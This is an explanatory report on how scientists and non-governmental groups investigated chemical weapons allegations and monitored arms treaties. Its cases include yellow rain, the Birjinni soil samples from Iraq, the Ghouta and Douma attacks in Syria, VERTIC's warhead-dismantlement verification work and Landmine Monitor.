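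Foord also questioned Meselson's motives. Meselson had argued in 1972 that the Biological Weapons Convention did not need strict verification because any use of such weapons would be obvious, and Foord thought he was now protecting that position. Foord added that Meselson had disputed the American accusation about Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city where anthrax broke out in 1979. That accusation was correct. According to The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19*, Meselson later investigated the outbreak and concluded that the anthrax had leaked from an illegal weapons facility. He published his findings with American and Russian colleagues in 1994. The episode is a reason to check his judgements, but it also shows that he was willing to publish a finding that damaged Moscow. Foord's suspicion does not explain why Porton and the Army's own chemists found no toxin.

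### What the scientists refuted

The scientists refuted the claim that the yellow material was a weapon. The case for trichothecenes also failed, because tests meant to confirm the positive results did not confirm them. Barss calls the toxin charge conclusively disproved, though Meselson gave him information and commented on his draft.

Meselson and Robinson go further and conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. They are probably right. A retired CIA officer wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers his station had questioned knew of such weapons. Hundreds of attacks should also have left some munitions behind. But a minority of refugees described agents of other colours, no Western observer saw any alleged attack, and some later authors still consider some kind of chemical attack plausible. The charge about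 Afghanistan received much less scrutiny. The American team spent two weeks in Pakistan in 1985 and could not reach a scientific conclusion.

The bee explanation is consistent with the Hmong having really suffered. Pathet Lao and Vietnamese forces attacked them heavily, and explosions, smoke and disease could have caused the symptoms they reported. Chemical attacks in other wars left much better physical evidence, including field samples from Iraq and Syria.

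### Meselson and the end of the American programme

By 1981 Meselson had long advised the government he was now contradicting. In February 1967 he and three colleagues delivered a petition with about 5,000 signatures to President Johnson's science adviser, asking for stronger restraints on chemical and biological weapons. On 30 April 1969 he briefed legislators in a closed session, according to a note accompanying Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

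Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now President Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that the two ran into each other at an airport while Kissinger was looking into biological weapons for Nixon. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists unpublished articles that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and a few months later he extended the decision to toxins.

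Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, which introduces an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit for the toxin decision. That is probably too generous. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the 1969 decision to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Nixon had already ordered a review, and the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. Meselson's friendship with Kissinger got his arguments to the right person while the government was looking for advice.

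### The Harvard Sussex Program and the chemical weapons treaty

Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist and patent lawyer, worked more through documents. He was the main author of a six-volume history of chemical and biological warfare and moved to the University of Sussex in 1971. From 1974 to 1992 he helped steer a study group on chemical weapons at Pugwash, an organisation of scientists from East and West. The University of Sussex's *In memory of Julian Perry Robinson* says that the group designed methods for inspecting chemical plants and that treaty negotiators later imitated its trial inspections.

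He and Meselson formalised their partnership as the Harvard Sussex Program. Feakes (2020), in *Julian Perry Robinson (1941–2020), Martin B. Malin (1961–2020)*, dates the program to 1990, but a foundation had given it money under that name in 1987. In 1988 the program started a bulletin, which became the journal of record in the field. Each early issue included a chronology of news, and the bulletin also published articles on the negotiations from the viewpoints of industry, Congress and developing countries, according to the contents listed in the Meselson Archive's *CBW Writings*. After states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the bulletin reported every quarter on the preparations for the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW. The treaty entered into force in April 1997.

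*The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Robinson and Meselson, 1993) summarised the treaty's 170 pages for outsiders. Members must destroy their chemical weapons within ten years, declare relevant industrial plants and accept routine inspections. If another member demands a challenge inspection, a state may take up to 120 hours to grant access and may cover equipment to protect secrets. The treaty also forbids the OPCW from publishing most of what it learns without the consent of the state concerned, so private groups cannot easily check the OPCW's work.

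It is hard to say how much the Program changed the treaty. Feakes, a United Nations official who had worked with Robinson, says that the Pugwash group had "a direct impact" on the negotiations, but he was writing an obituary and does not identify a clause that came from the group. Robinson wrote only that his early work had "perhaps contributed" to the two conventions. In 2004, he and Meselson published a draft of another treaty, which would have made it an international crime to develop or use these weapons, but states have not adopted it.

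Much of their influence depended on people in government who trusted them. Robinson advised the British authority responsible for the treaty, and The Nation reports that an American arms control official once broke protocol in London to see him instead of British officials. Such contacts could give the two men information and a hearing, but could not make a government admit an error. Meselson had a friend close to the president in 1969, when the president wanted options. In the 1980s he had sources in laboratories and embassies, but the officials who had made the accusation had reason to defend it.

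### Foundation money and an unfinished archive

The MacArthur Foundation was the Program's main funder for many years. Its *University of Sussex, Science Policy Research Unit* lists ten grants for this work between 1984 and 2006, worth about $3.4 million, or about $135,000 a year over the 25 years they covered. The foundation also made grants to the Harvard side. The money came from neither the American nor the Soviet government, and it lasted long enough for Robinson to build a collection that would have been impossible in a short project.

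The foundation's last listed grant, in 2006, was partly to modernise the archive for future researchers. The archive was still on paper when Robinson died of Covid-19 in April 2020. It holds roughly 750,000 sides, and the university had reinforced a floor to bear the weight. In 2021 The Nation described the project's future as at risk. Digitisation began in earnest only in 2024, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York made a twelve-month grant, described on its *University of Sussex* grants page as a "one-time only grant".

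Harvard Sussex Program's *SHIB progress statistics* (2026) reports that by March 2026 staff had matched about 87,000 sides to the archive's subject files, or only about 12 percent of the paper collection. Copyright law prevents them from putting many of the documents online, so the public version is essentially a catalogue. It runs on a temporary website, and Harvard Sussex Program's *SHIB Gateway Page* states that the project is seeking more money and has no funding to add current documents. Even so, the page listed 115 documents added within seven days, the newest published on 2 December 2026.

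## Proof of chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria

Investigators of yellow rain never recovered an authenticated chemical munition. Two American human rights groups had better evidence from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq that Iraqi aircraft attacked in 1988. They collected soil and bomb fragments there in 1992, and a British government laboratory found chemicals that sarin and mustard gas leave behind. In 2013 a far larger sarin attack struck Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus. Outside investigators could not go there, so they worked from videos, photographs and satellite images. They identified the rockets correctly, but some traced one rocket to a base far beyond its range.

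### Soil and bomb fragments from Birjinni

In August 1988, shortly after the ceasefire in its war with Iran, Saddam Hussein's government began a major offensive against the Kurds. That October, a team from Physicians for Human Rights, a group that uses medicine and science to investigate abuses, examined and interviewed dozens of refugees. The team concluded that Iraq had dropped mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and at least one nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the body's control of its muscles. It could not identify the nerve agent. The group's *Prohibited Weapons* recounts that the findings made the front page of the New York Times and prompted hearings in the US Senate.

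By 1992 Kurdish forces held much of northern Iraq, so the group could return with Human Rights Watch without Baghdad's permission. They first considered investigating Warmeli, another village that Iraq had gassed, but the victims' relatives had scattered and the bodies had lain in the open for years. Human Rights Watch's *The Chemical Weapons Attack on Birjinni* explains that Birjinni had surviving eyewitnesses and two victims whom soldiers had buried in their clothes soon after the attack.

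The witnesses said three aircraft had each dropped four bombs on the morning of 25 August 1988. The smoke smelled of apples at first and then turned bitter, and people struggled to breathe. Most of those who ran uphill escaped. A farmer's father and five-year-old son went down to an orchard in a ravine, where the smoke settled and killed them. Two of the farmer's brothers died in a cave.

James Briscoe, the team's archaeologist, found three clusters of four bombs, as the witnesses had described. He examined one cluster closely. Its four craters lay in a straight line about 30 metres apart. Rusted casings, aluminium inner canisters and tail fins lay beside two of them. One part was a heavy lid with a spout, which would suit a bomb filled with liquid. He took soil from the centre and two edges of each crater.

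The anthropologist Clyde Snow directed the exhumation of the man and the boy. Neither skeleton showed any injury, which was consistent with gas, but many causes of death leave no mark on bone. The team did not expect poison to have survived in the graves and regarded the search for it as an experiment in which a negative result would mean little. The laboratory found no poison in the grave samples, although it tested only about three grams of clothing.

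### Why the compounds were strong evidence

The samples went to Porton Down, the laboratory that had found pollen but no toxins in yellow rain. Its chemists used gas chromatography, which separates the compounds in a sample, and mass spectrometry, which identifies each one from the masses of its fragments. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) lists this combination as one of the two main techniques that the OPCW's designated laboratories use today.

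Sarin's chemical name is isopropyl methylphosphonofluoridate, as Riches (2013), in *Analysis of Polar Nerve Agent Hydrolysis Products*, notes. Water breaks it down in two steps:

1. Water replaces the fluorine atom, leaving isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (iPMPA).
2. The isopropyl part then comes off more slowly, leaving methylphosphonic acid (MPA).

The iPMPA showed that Iraq had used sarin. MPA alone would have shown only that Iraq had used one of the several nerve agents that break down into it. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) calls iPMPA "a unique fingerprint" of sarin and reports that the chemists found "unequivocal" residues of both acids in six samples, which included pieces of metal.

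The six samples from the other two craters contained mustard gas, its breakdown product thiodiglycol, or both. Thiodiglycol alone would have been weaker evidence, because it is also an industrial chemical and Iraq made mustard gas from it. But these samples also contained two rarer breakdown products of mustard gas and the explosive tetryl. Alastair Hay, a British toxicologist who advised the groups, said chemical munitions often contain tetryl.

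The results depended heavily on where researchers dug. *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents* describes ten other soil samples, collected in August and September 1992 from farmed areas that Iraq had gassed, and six control samples from elsewhere. Porton Down also tested soil from the town of Halabja, where an Iraqi gas attack killed an estimated 5,000 people, and from two other attack sites. It found neither the poisons nor their breakdown products, according to *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail*. Iraq had certainly gassed Halabja, so clean soil years later does not prove that no attack took place. The Porton chemists thought that traces could last more than four years only where the initial contamination was heavy, such as at the bottom of a bomb crater.

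### Who held the samples

The value of a chemical test as evidence depends on showing where the sample came from. Human Rights Watch therefore published a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who had held the samples. Briscoe bagged and labelled them in Birjinni on 10 June 1992 and gave them to Snow the same day. Ten days later Snow passed them to Kenneth Anderson of Human Rights Watch, who carried them in his luggage to Istanbul and New York. They then went by courier to Snow in Oklahoma, to Physicians for Human Rights in Boston and to Hay in Leeds, who kept them until October. Porton Down locked them in a refrigerator on 5 October and opened them on 2 February 1993. According to the record, nobody unpacked them on the way.

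A defence lawyer could still challenge this evidence. Groups that had already accused Iraq, or people helping them, held the samples for nearly four months, and the announcement gives results from only one laboratory. But accidental contamination would not easily put mustard gas residues in the samples from two craters and sarin residues in those from the other two. A forger would have needed access to the right chemicals and a reason to divide them that way. The laboratory also belonged to a government that had no part in collecting the samples.

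### Iraq and the later trials

The two groups announced the result on 29 April 1993. Iraq had admitted using chemical weapons in this period but denied these attacks on the Kurds. UN inspectors had found stocks of mustard gas and nerve agents in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hay pointed out that the soil now showed Iraq had used them. Porton's director, Graham Pearson, hoped the discovery would help deter other governments from using chemical weapons, since they could no longer count on the weather to destroy the evidence. The discovery could do little to change Iraq's conduct, because the inspectors were already overseeing the destruction of its chemical weapons.

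Thirteen years later, in November 2006, Snow testified about the evidence for four hours at Saddam Hussein's trial for genocide against the Kurds. He was the first forensic expert to testify there. Reuters reported that he described the two unmarked skeletons and then the laboratory's findings from the four craters. The defence questioned his credentials, and Saddam objected that the court should use experts from countries that had not taken part in "the aggression". Physicians for Human Rights also gave the court its 1988 and 1993 findings at the court's request, according to the group's *PHR Documentation of Chemical Weapons Attacks Against Kurds*.

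Iraq hanged Saddam for another crime before the trial ended. International Crimes Database's *Al Anfal* reports that in June 2007 the tribunal convicted five of the six remaining defendants and sentenced three of them to death, including Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid. The soil from one village must have been only a small part of the case, since prosecutors said up to 180,000 people died in the campaign. But it gave the court physical evidence of something survivors had been saying since 1988.

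Dutch prosecutors won a conviction over Iraq's chemical attacks without this evidence. Frans van Anraat, a businessman, had sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) records that Dutch judges acquitted him of helping to commit genocide but convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and that an appeal court raised his sentence from 15 years to 17. The Hague District Court (2010) lists the nine attacks covered by the conviction, and Birjinni is not one of them. The central evidence against him concerned who had supplied the chemical and when.

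### The rockets that hit Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets struck two opposition-held areas 16 kilometres apart, Zamalka in Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya in Western Ghouta. Dozens of videos of the dead and dying appeared online that morning. Human Rights Watch could not reach either place. Its report *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013) describes how staff interviewed more than ten witnesses and three doctors by Skype, had a chemical weapons expert review the victims' symptoms, and contacted the people who had filmed the rockets. The staff confirmed the locations by matching buildings in the videos to satellite images.

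They had help from Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who wrote as Brown Moses and later founded the investigative group Bellingcat. In *Piecing together open source evidence from the Syrian Sarin attacks*, Higgins explains how he identified the rocket from Moadamiya. A video showed UN inspectors laying a tape measure along it. He copied the image of the tape across the rocket's body to measure its width, which was 140 millimetres and matched the Soviet M-14. Reference books listed only three warheads for this rocket, containing high explosive, smoke or 2.2 kilograms of sarin. The victims had no blast injuries or burns, so Human Rights Watch considered a chemical warhead the strongest remaining possibility.

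The rocket from Zamalka was in none of the reference books, but Higgins had seen the same type in videos of earlier attacks. A local activist photographed and measured the pieces. The warhead was a thin-walled drum that could hold 50 to 60 litres, with a small charge to burst it open. Its screw cap was too small for filling it easily with a solid and would not have held in a gas, so the contents were probably liquid, as sarin is at room temperature. An explosive version of the rocket had black numbers and no filling hole, while the rockets linked to chemical attacks had red numbers.

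UN inspectors confirmed from samples that the liquid was sarin, which the videos and the shape of the warhead could not prove. The inspectors had no mandate to name the attacker, but Human Rights Watch had already judged the Syrian government "almost certainly responsible", because videos showed government forces firing rockets of this type and nobody had documented the opposition with them. Much of this evidence came from activists on the opposition's side, but the UN inspectors examined some of the same wreckage, which made it harder to claim that the activists had invented the evidence.

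### A line to the wrong place

The UN report also gave the directions from which three rockets had come. One rocket's motor had stuck in soft earth, pointing back along its path on a bearing of 285 degrees, a little north of due west. The inspectors concluded that the rocket had been travelling in the opposite direction, at 105 degrees. *How UN-OPCW Falsely Fingered Syria for the Ghouta Attack* (2017), a blog post that rejects the case against the government, quotes this passage and argues from photographs of the scene that the inspectors got the angle badly wrong.

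On 17 September 2013, Human Rights Watch's *Mapping the Sarin Flight Path* extended the UN's lines on a map. The line from the eastern suburbs and those from Moadamiya met at the base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, about 9.5 kilometres from both areas. That is within the 140-millimetre rocket's maximum range of 9.8 kilometres. Human Rights Watch said it did not know the larger rocket's range, but wrote that the distance was "well within range of most rocket systems."

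It had reason to be more careful. A week earlier, it had itself reported that the larger rocket's clumsy shape would make it "relatively short ranged". A bearing gives a direction but not a distance, and two lines that are not parallel will usually cross somewhere. Damascus had many bases, so finding one where the lines crossed was less significant than it looked.

The published map carried the caveat "This isn't conclusive". Peter Bouckaert, the group's emergencies director, was less cautious with the press. The Portland Press Herald reported him as saying that, if the UN had measured correctly, it was "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had come from government-controlled land. EA WorldView notes that the New York Times had also assumed a range of about nine kilometres.

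The first correction came from an anonymous blogger called Sasa Wawa, according to Truthout. The blogger's *Estimating the UMLACA Range* (2013) simulated the rocket's flight and put its range at about 2.5 kilometres, with an upper limit of 3.5 kilometres if it flew slower than sound. Higgins checked the range using a video that showed the launch and impact of an explosive version in a single shot. He found a delay of roughly six seconds between the flash and the bang. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the delay meant a distance of about two kilometres. The base was almost three times as far away as the blogger's upper limit.

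The mistake did not clear the government. The western rocket could still have come from the base, or from anywhere else on its line between 3.8 and 9.8 kilometres away. But the map had seemed to identify a particular unit, and the eastern rocket no longer supported that claim.

### The case made by Lloyd and Postol

Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the rocket's short range to dispute the US government's intelligence on the attack. They first estimated the range at about three kilometres, as Chivers (2014) reported in *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria*, and later at two. *Possible Implications of Faulty US Technical Intelligence in the Damascus Nerve Agent* (2016), a copy of their main points, argues that a rocket with a range of two kilometres could not have reached Eastern Ghouta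 from the area that the Syrian government held, according to a map the White House published on 30 August 2013. Lloyd and Postol warned that mistaken intelligence could have led to an unjustified American attack.

Lloyd and Postol did not deny that there had been a sarin attack. In *How Intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?* (2014), they counted at least 12 rockets in Zamalka, each able to carry more than 50 litres. According to Transcend Media Service's *New Analysis of Rocket Used In Syria Chemical Attack Undercuts U.S. Claims*, they also acknowledged that their argument covered only Zamalka and that the smaller rockets southwest of the city could have come from government territory.

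They were right about the range, but their conclusion about the launch site depended on the White House map, which left large areas unmarked. Higgins filled in one of those areas using more than 20 videos by ANNA News, a Russian-language channel that had filmed alongside Syrian troops from June to mid-August. He matched buildings in the footage to satellite pictures and found that the army had captured a strip of land between the districts of Jobar and Qaboun. Opposition videos of attacks on army checkpoints gave him further positions, and a satellite picture from 24 August showed tanks there. The five rocket impact sites he located were all within 2 to 2.5 kilometres of this strip.

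This was a good answer to the claim that the government had no launch site within range, but it did not establish exactly where the rockets had come from. Higgins thought three of them had come from the north. That is hard to reconcile with the UN's bearing of nearly due west, unless there was more than one launch site or someone measured wrongly. Lloyd and Postol thought there had probably been several launchers.

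In the London Review of Books' *Whose sarin?*, the journalist Seymour Hersh raised a different objection, that American intelligence knew the Syrian army was not the only party with access to sarin. Just Security replied that Hersh had left out intercepted calls in which a defence ministry official demanded answers from a chemical weapons unit just after the Ghouta attack. Even if a rebel group had some sarin, the attack required hundreds of litres and a type of rocket that nobody had seen rebels use. In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. That is strong evidence against the government, though no UN body has formally named it as the attacker.

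### A treaty accepted under threat

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when the rockets fell, as Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) noted that day. Within a month it had agreed to join and give up its stockpile, mainly because President Obama threatened to bomb Syria and the United States and Russia then reached a deal. Human Rights Watch published its report the week of that deal, and most of the work on the rocket's range came later. Outside investigators helped the public understand the attack, but there is little sign that they persuaded the Syrian government to join.

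The deal removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, although *Bad intelligence* (Drechsel, 2014) reported early delays, and the attacks continued. On 4 April 2017, sarin or a similar substance killed at least 90 people in Khan Sheikhoun, in northern Syria. Human Rights Watch reported in May that a nerve agent had been used, and the OPCW confirmed this that summer. Human Rights Watch's *Forgotten Chemical Attacks in Syria* (2017) also describes an apparent nerve agent attack in December 2016 on Jrouh, a village in the Hama countryside. The attack had received almost no attention. Two people from the village described it to the group's researcher in a town near Raqqa.

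Postol also disputed the White House's account of Khan Sheikhoun, in *The Nerve Gas Attack Described in White House Report Did Not Occur*. An editor's note warns that the article contains an important error, which he corrected in a later report. He had been right about the rocket's range in 2013, but readers who trusted him for that reason could have been misled four years later.

### Douma and a dispute among inspectors

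On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, an opposition-held town in Eastern Ghouta, and two yellow gas cylinders were found on and inside apartment buildings. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later. OPCW inspectors did not reach the scene until 21 April, when the government and Russian forces already controlled it. In 2019 the OPCW concluded it had reasonable grounds to believe somebody had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

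Leaked documents then revealed a disagreement inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked on the case, thought someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If so, the attack could have been staged. The OPCW's leadership rejected his assessment and said he had not had access to all the evidence.

The leaks also caused problems for outside investigators. The research group Forensic Architecture had worked with the New York Times on a three-dimensional model of one of the buildings, and had found that the damage fitted a cylinder falling from the air. Before the leaks, outsiders could treat OPCW reports as firmer evidence and check their own work against them. Afterwards, a sceptic could reject both the model and the official finding, and groups that defended the OPCW looked partisan to their critics. In January 2023 a separate OPCW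 team, with the power to name attackers, concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that 43 people had died. The team examined the rival explanations in detail, but its report could not satisfy people who distrusted the OPCW itself.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW back in. In early 2025 medical workers who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressured them into denying the attack. Russia had used such denials in 2018 to argue that the attack was staged, so the new statements removed an important part of that case. The OPCW also said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. Its first visits mainly searched for leftover weapons and documents, and did not establish exactly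 where the rockets of August 2013 had come from.

Prosecutors have used some of the outsiders' evidence. The Syrian Archive, which preserves and checks videos of the war, joined survivors and other groups in filing criminal complaints in Germany, France and Sweden. French judges issued a warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the Ghouta attacks. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because Assad was head of state when the judges issued it, and judges then issued a new one. Assad lives in Russia, so a trial with him present is unlikely for now.

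### Who pays for Bellingcat

Higgins began his blog in 2012 as an amateur and launched Bellingcat in 2014 with money from online donors. Bellingcat has since earned money from training workshops and received grants from the European Commission, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, the Open Society Foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy, which gets most of its money from the US Congress. Bellingcat says it does not accept money directly from national governments. Human Rights Watch says it takes no government money, directly or indirectly.

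Critics, including the Russian government, call Bellingcat a tool of Western states. Russia banned it as an "undesirable" organisation in 2022 and has an obvious interest in discrediting a group that has accused it of serious crimes. But the concern about grants from Western public bodies is reasonable, because funders can influence which crimes a group investigates even if they never influence its conclusions. This objection is weaker for the work on Ghouta, which Higgins began before Bellingcat existed. He published the videos and measurements, so people who disagreed with him about the culprit could check them. Sasa Wawa, Lloyd and Postol did their own calculations and got nearly the same range.

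## Groups that monitor treaties: VERTIC and Landmine Monitor

VERTIC and Landmine Monitor do ongoing monitoring, whereas the outsiders who studied Birjinni and Ghouta began work after a particular attack. VERTIC, a London charity founded in 1986, mostly studies how to verify governments' promises. Landmine Monitor, which anti-landmine campaigners started in 1998, reports every year on which governments have kept theirs. Both depend heavily on money from governments, including some that belong to the treaties they work on.

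### VERTIC's technical and legal work

VERTIC, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, is a small organisation whose latest income was about £1.7 million, according to NGO Explorer's *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)*. Its researchers publish studies of monitoring and compliance, and its lawyers help governments join treaties and write them into national law, as VERTIC's *Building Trust Through Verification* explains.

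VERTIC's legal work matters because a treaty binds a state, but prosecutors usually cannot charge a citizen with breaking it until parliament makes the banned act a crime. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2010) considers VERTIC's help crucial to the Biological Weapons Convention, which, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate. VERTIC can do this work only with governments that want its help, so it has little to offer where a government intends to cheat.

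### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

If a nuclear-armed state lets foreign inspectors watch it dismantle a warhead, the inspectors need to know that the warhead is real, because the state could take apart a dummy and keep the weapon. They could measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement might reveal what the warhead contains and how it works.

The host would then lose a military secret. If the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, both sides might also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids nuclear-armed members to help other countries get the bomb and forbids members without nuclear weapons to accept such help.

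At an NPT conference in 2005, Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying warhead dismantlement, and its research with Norway began in 2007. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, calls this the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

Their answer was an information barrier, a device that stands between the detector and the inspectors. Slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, show how it works:

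1. A detector measures the closed container and produces a signal that mixes classified and unclassified information.
2. Electronics inside the barrier separate and process the signal, for instance by comparing it with a threshold that both sides have agreed on.
3. Only unclassified information comes out. In the simplest case, this is a yes or a no.

The inspectors never see the measurement itself, so they have to trust the box. They may fear that the host has rigged it to give a positive result for any object, while the host may fear that it secretly stores the data. British and Norwegian engineers therefore designed the hardware and software together and tried to make the equipment easy for both sides to authenticate.

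Even a perfect barrier tests only for what its designers chose. If it tests for plutonium, a dummy with some plutonium inside could pass. Inspectors also have to follow the container through the site to be sure nobody swaps it. The host can let them in while controlling where they go and what they see, an arrangement called managed access.

### The exercises in Norway and Britain

The two countries tested these methods by playing invented states. Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons, and Norway played the nuclear-armed host, "Torland". Because Norway has no nuclear weapons in reality, a mistake by the hosts could not give away a real warhead design.

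In December 2008 the British team visited a mock-up of a dismantlement plant in Norway and negotiated the terms of an inspection. The team returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling of a single imaginary warhead. The British and Norwegian teams also ran the first field test of their information barrier technology, using two prototypes, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). Later in the programme, Britain played Torland and hosted a visit that focused more on how safety and security rules affect an inspection.

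VERTIC took part in the UK–Norway exercise as an observer. Its director, Andreas Persbo, presented his observations alongside officials' description of the exercise in a talk at an NPT meeting in May 2009 (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009), *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*). The following year VERTIC published a longer study, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), with a chapter on the exercises. In the study, Karam (2010) calls it VERTIC's "independent account" of the project.

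That independence was limited, since IDSA listed the Norwegian government among VERTIC's major funders that year. VERTIC was closer to a partner than a watchdog. This would seriously weaken an investigation of misconduct, but here other governments mainly needed a clear description of a new procedure, and an observer with no weapons secrets could publish one more freely than officials could.

The exercises showed that the procedure was workable between friendly governments. But in a separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011, the players' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Britain and Norway later ran exercises with King's College London to study confidence directly, with students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States taking part.

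### A treaty without inspectors

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, which had collected soil at Birjinni that June. The campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, and governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December.

The treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. They must also report on their progress, but the treaty set up no inspectorate to check their reports. The ICBL created Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to do some of that checking. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime", though "not a technical verification system or a formal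 inspection regime".

The Monitor's staff work to an annual timetable. For the 2025 edition, they did their research and updated the country profiles between January and October. More than a dozen researchers contributed, covering over 30 countries. Senior staff and a committee of five non-governmental organisations reviewed the text. The ICBL published it on 1 December, the day the treaty's members opened their annual meeting in Geneva.

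The researchers rely mainly on public information and do not go into war zones. For Myanmar, they used photographs of mines that armed groups had captured from the army, news reports, a database of conflict events and submissions from a Karen human rights group. Much of this material is partisan, because media close to the army or to its opponents mostly publish incidents they can blame on the other side. Local reporters also use "landmine" for roadside bombs that fighters set off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban, so the researchers have to work out which kind of device exploded.

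Governments can give their side before publication. A Myanmar defence official told the Monitor in 2019 that soldiers laid mines around their camps when they were few in number or under attack. Thailand sent the ICBL its evidence against Cambodia in August 2025, and the Monitor interviewed the Thai ambassador to the UN that October. After publication, the Monitor invites governments to send corrections, and it updates its country profiles online.

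### How the Monitor grades allegations

The Monitor's wording shows how strong it thinks the evidence is. In the 2025 edition, the main grades were roughly these:

- **A plain statement of use.** Russia had used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. Two of them, the PMN-4 and the POM-3, had never been in Ukraine's stockpile, which makes it much harder to blame Ukraine for them.
- **"Credible information".** Ukrainian forces had fired rockets carrying mines into the city of Izium in 2022, while Russia occupied it.
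- **"Indications".** Ukraine had probably used more mines in 2024 and 2025. The evidence included videos by soldiers on both sides, but the Monitor could not verify exactly where the mines fell.
- **An allegation by a named party.** Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, and Cambodia denied it.

Separate grades let the Monitor report a weak claim without endorsing it, but the editors applied them inconsistently. The chapter on mine use lists Ukraine among the states whose new use the Monitor had "identified", whereas the summary mentions only "increasing indications". By the 2026 edition, the Monitor had found that Ukraine was using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It also found evidence of use by "unconfirmed actors" on the Thai-Cambodian border.

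### An answer from Ukraine and none from Myanmar

In January 2023, Human Rights Watch accused Ukraine, which belongs to the treaty, of using landmines around Izium. It had interviewed more than 100 people and counted at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine's foreign ministry said the same day that the authorities would study the findings. In March, a UN commission of inquiry also concluded that Ukrainian forces had likely used the mines.

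A committee of treaty members raised the matter with Ukraine. At a treaty meeting in June 2024, Ukraine announced that its security service had opened a criminal investigation into mine use by "unidentified military personnel", and gave a case number. By late 2025 it had provided no update.

Landmine Monitor deserves only part of the credit for this. The finding came from Human Rights Watch, which also helps oversee the Monitor, so the Monitor's report was not independent confirmation. But the Monitor did bring the accusation to the attention of the treaty's other members each year. The result was an answer and an investigation, with no published conclusion and no sign that Ukraine had stopped using mines.

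Myanmar has never joined the treaty, and the Monitor's reports have not stopped its army from using mines. The Monitor has documented this use every year since its first edition in 1999. Myanmar has voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the ban since 2022, but its army's use of mines has increased. In 2024 the Monitor recorded 2,029 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in Myanmar, double the figure for the year before and the most of any country. It recorded 1,891 in 2025, again the most of any country.

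### Money from the governments under review

The Monitor's listed funders in 2025 were private donors, the Holy See and the governments of Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. All the state funders except the United States were members of the treaty, so the Monitor was assessing governments that paid for its work.

Landmine Monitor prints a notice that its supporters are not responsible for the content and do not necessarily endorse it. The American money could pay for research on contaminated land, casualties, clearance and aid, but not for the chapter on who makes, trades and uses mines. In that chapter, the Monitor criticised the United States for two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, announced in November and December 2024, which seemed to reverse an export moratorium from 1992.

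The Monitor also complained that other members had reacted weakly to recent breaches and withdrawals, a criticism that applies to most of its funders. These are fairly mild tests of its independence, because none of its funders was accused of laying mines. A well-documented accusation against a funder such as Norway or Germany would be a harder test.

Funding for work on mines as a whole has become less secure. International donors gave $761 million in 2024, 5 percent less than the year before, and the five largest provided 62 percent of it. The United States, long the largest national donor although it never joined the treaty, then cut its aid, according to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* (2025). Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that some programmes closed after the freeze. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor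 out now* (2026) adds that a few countries at war receive a growing share of the money.

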